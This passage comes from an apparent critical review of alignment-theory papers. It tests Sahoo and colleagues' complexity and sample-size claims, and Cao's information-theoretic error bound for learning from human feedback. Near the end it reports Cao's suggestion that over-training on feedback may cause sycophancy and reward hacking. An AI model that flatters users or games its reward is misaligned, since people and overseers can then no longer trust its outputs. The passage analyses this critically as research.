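operations, where c is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context. But the paper contains no proof. It states the trilemma only informally, and its section on limitations calls the complexity arguments sketches based on worst-case reasoning.

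The formula also implies, oddly, that serving more people takes fewer operations if n is the size of the population. Sahoo and colleagues say that the amount of computation becomes prohibitive beyond about a million people and 50 dimensions. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and κ = 1, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ operations at that point, which a single modern AI chip can perform in roughly ten seconds. The highest figure in the paper, 10⁵¹ operations, is out of reach, but it requires about 166 dimensions, and the paper includes no method for measuring the actual number of dimensions.

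The exponential term makes sense only if the right behaviour in each context is independent of the right behaviour in all the others. Fifty yes-or-no features define about 10¹⁵ contexts, and a developer would then have to learn the right behaviour for each one separately. If each feature instead adds a fixed amount to the value of a response, the developer has to learn only about 50 numbers. Real values probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and the paper doesn't test where.

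Sahoo and colleagues also say that true global representation takes 10 to 100 million samples, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in current practice. They don't derive the larger range, and a smaller number seems sufficient under their own definition of representativeness, at least for one fixed policy. If about 18,000 randomly chosen people each gave an accurate rating between 0 and 1, that would be enough to estimate the policy's average rating to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large or diverse the population is. Training would need more people because it has to evaluate many policies, but the number still wouldn't grow with the population. The range for current practice is also doubtful, since InstructGPT's rankings alone covered about 33,000 prompts.

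This small number also reflects a weakness in the definition, because a reward can give the right average and still ignore a minority entirely, the failure Sahoo and colleagues most want to prevent. Their concern about narrow groups of labellers is reasonable, as is their point that more varied feedback can be easier to manipulate. But these are observations about current practice and don't prove an impossibility theorem.

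### How much information can one judgement carry?

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, proves a limit based on the information in people's feedback. A person has to form a judgement about what they want and then express it, and each step can lose information. Let C be the most that the resulting feedback can reveal about the person's true wishes, in nats. Suppose those wishes are equally likely to be any of M targets, and each target requires a different action. Then

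error rate ≥ 1 − (C + log 2)/log M

This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from limited information. For example, one error-free comparison carries at most one bit (0.69 nats) of information, so with 1,000 possible targets, the error rate after a single comparison is at least 80%. Cao's version also covers losses other than simple errors.

The formula doesn't contain the size of the data set, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't overcome the limit. This is correct within the model, but only because each decision concerns a new target and the system receives just one piece of feedback about it. The theorem also assumes that the context, such as the user's prompt, doesn't help identify the target.

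In ordinary preference fine-tuning, many labels concern the same target, such as what people generally regard as a helpful answer. Information from separate labels then adds up, so T labels can carry up to TC nats. With a trillion possible targets and one bit per label, the lower limit on the error rate falls to zero after about 40 labels. Actual labels are noisy and often repeat one another, so training would need many more, but extra labels could still lower any remaining limit.

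Cao presents the lower limit and an upper limit on the error as an interval governed by the same capacity, C. The upper limit is the error on the training data plus a penalty, and capacity contributes about √(C/2) to this penalty, however large the data set is. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as feedback becomes more informative. The contribution is 0.59 at one bit and at least 1 from two nats upwards, where the upper limit is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

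Cao also suggests that once a model has extracted the useful information from the feedback, further training fits the feedback's quirks, which could explain sycophancy and reward hacking. The theorems are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a limit on how much a model can learn from its data doesn't determine what it learns.

The lower limit matters most for personalisation. A chatbot with only one comparison from a new user can't reliably identify which of 1,000 tastes that user has, even with millions of comparisons from other people, unless those comparisons show that some tastes are much more common than others. It would have to ask more questions or infer the user's taste from the conversation.
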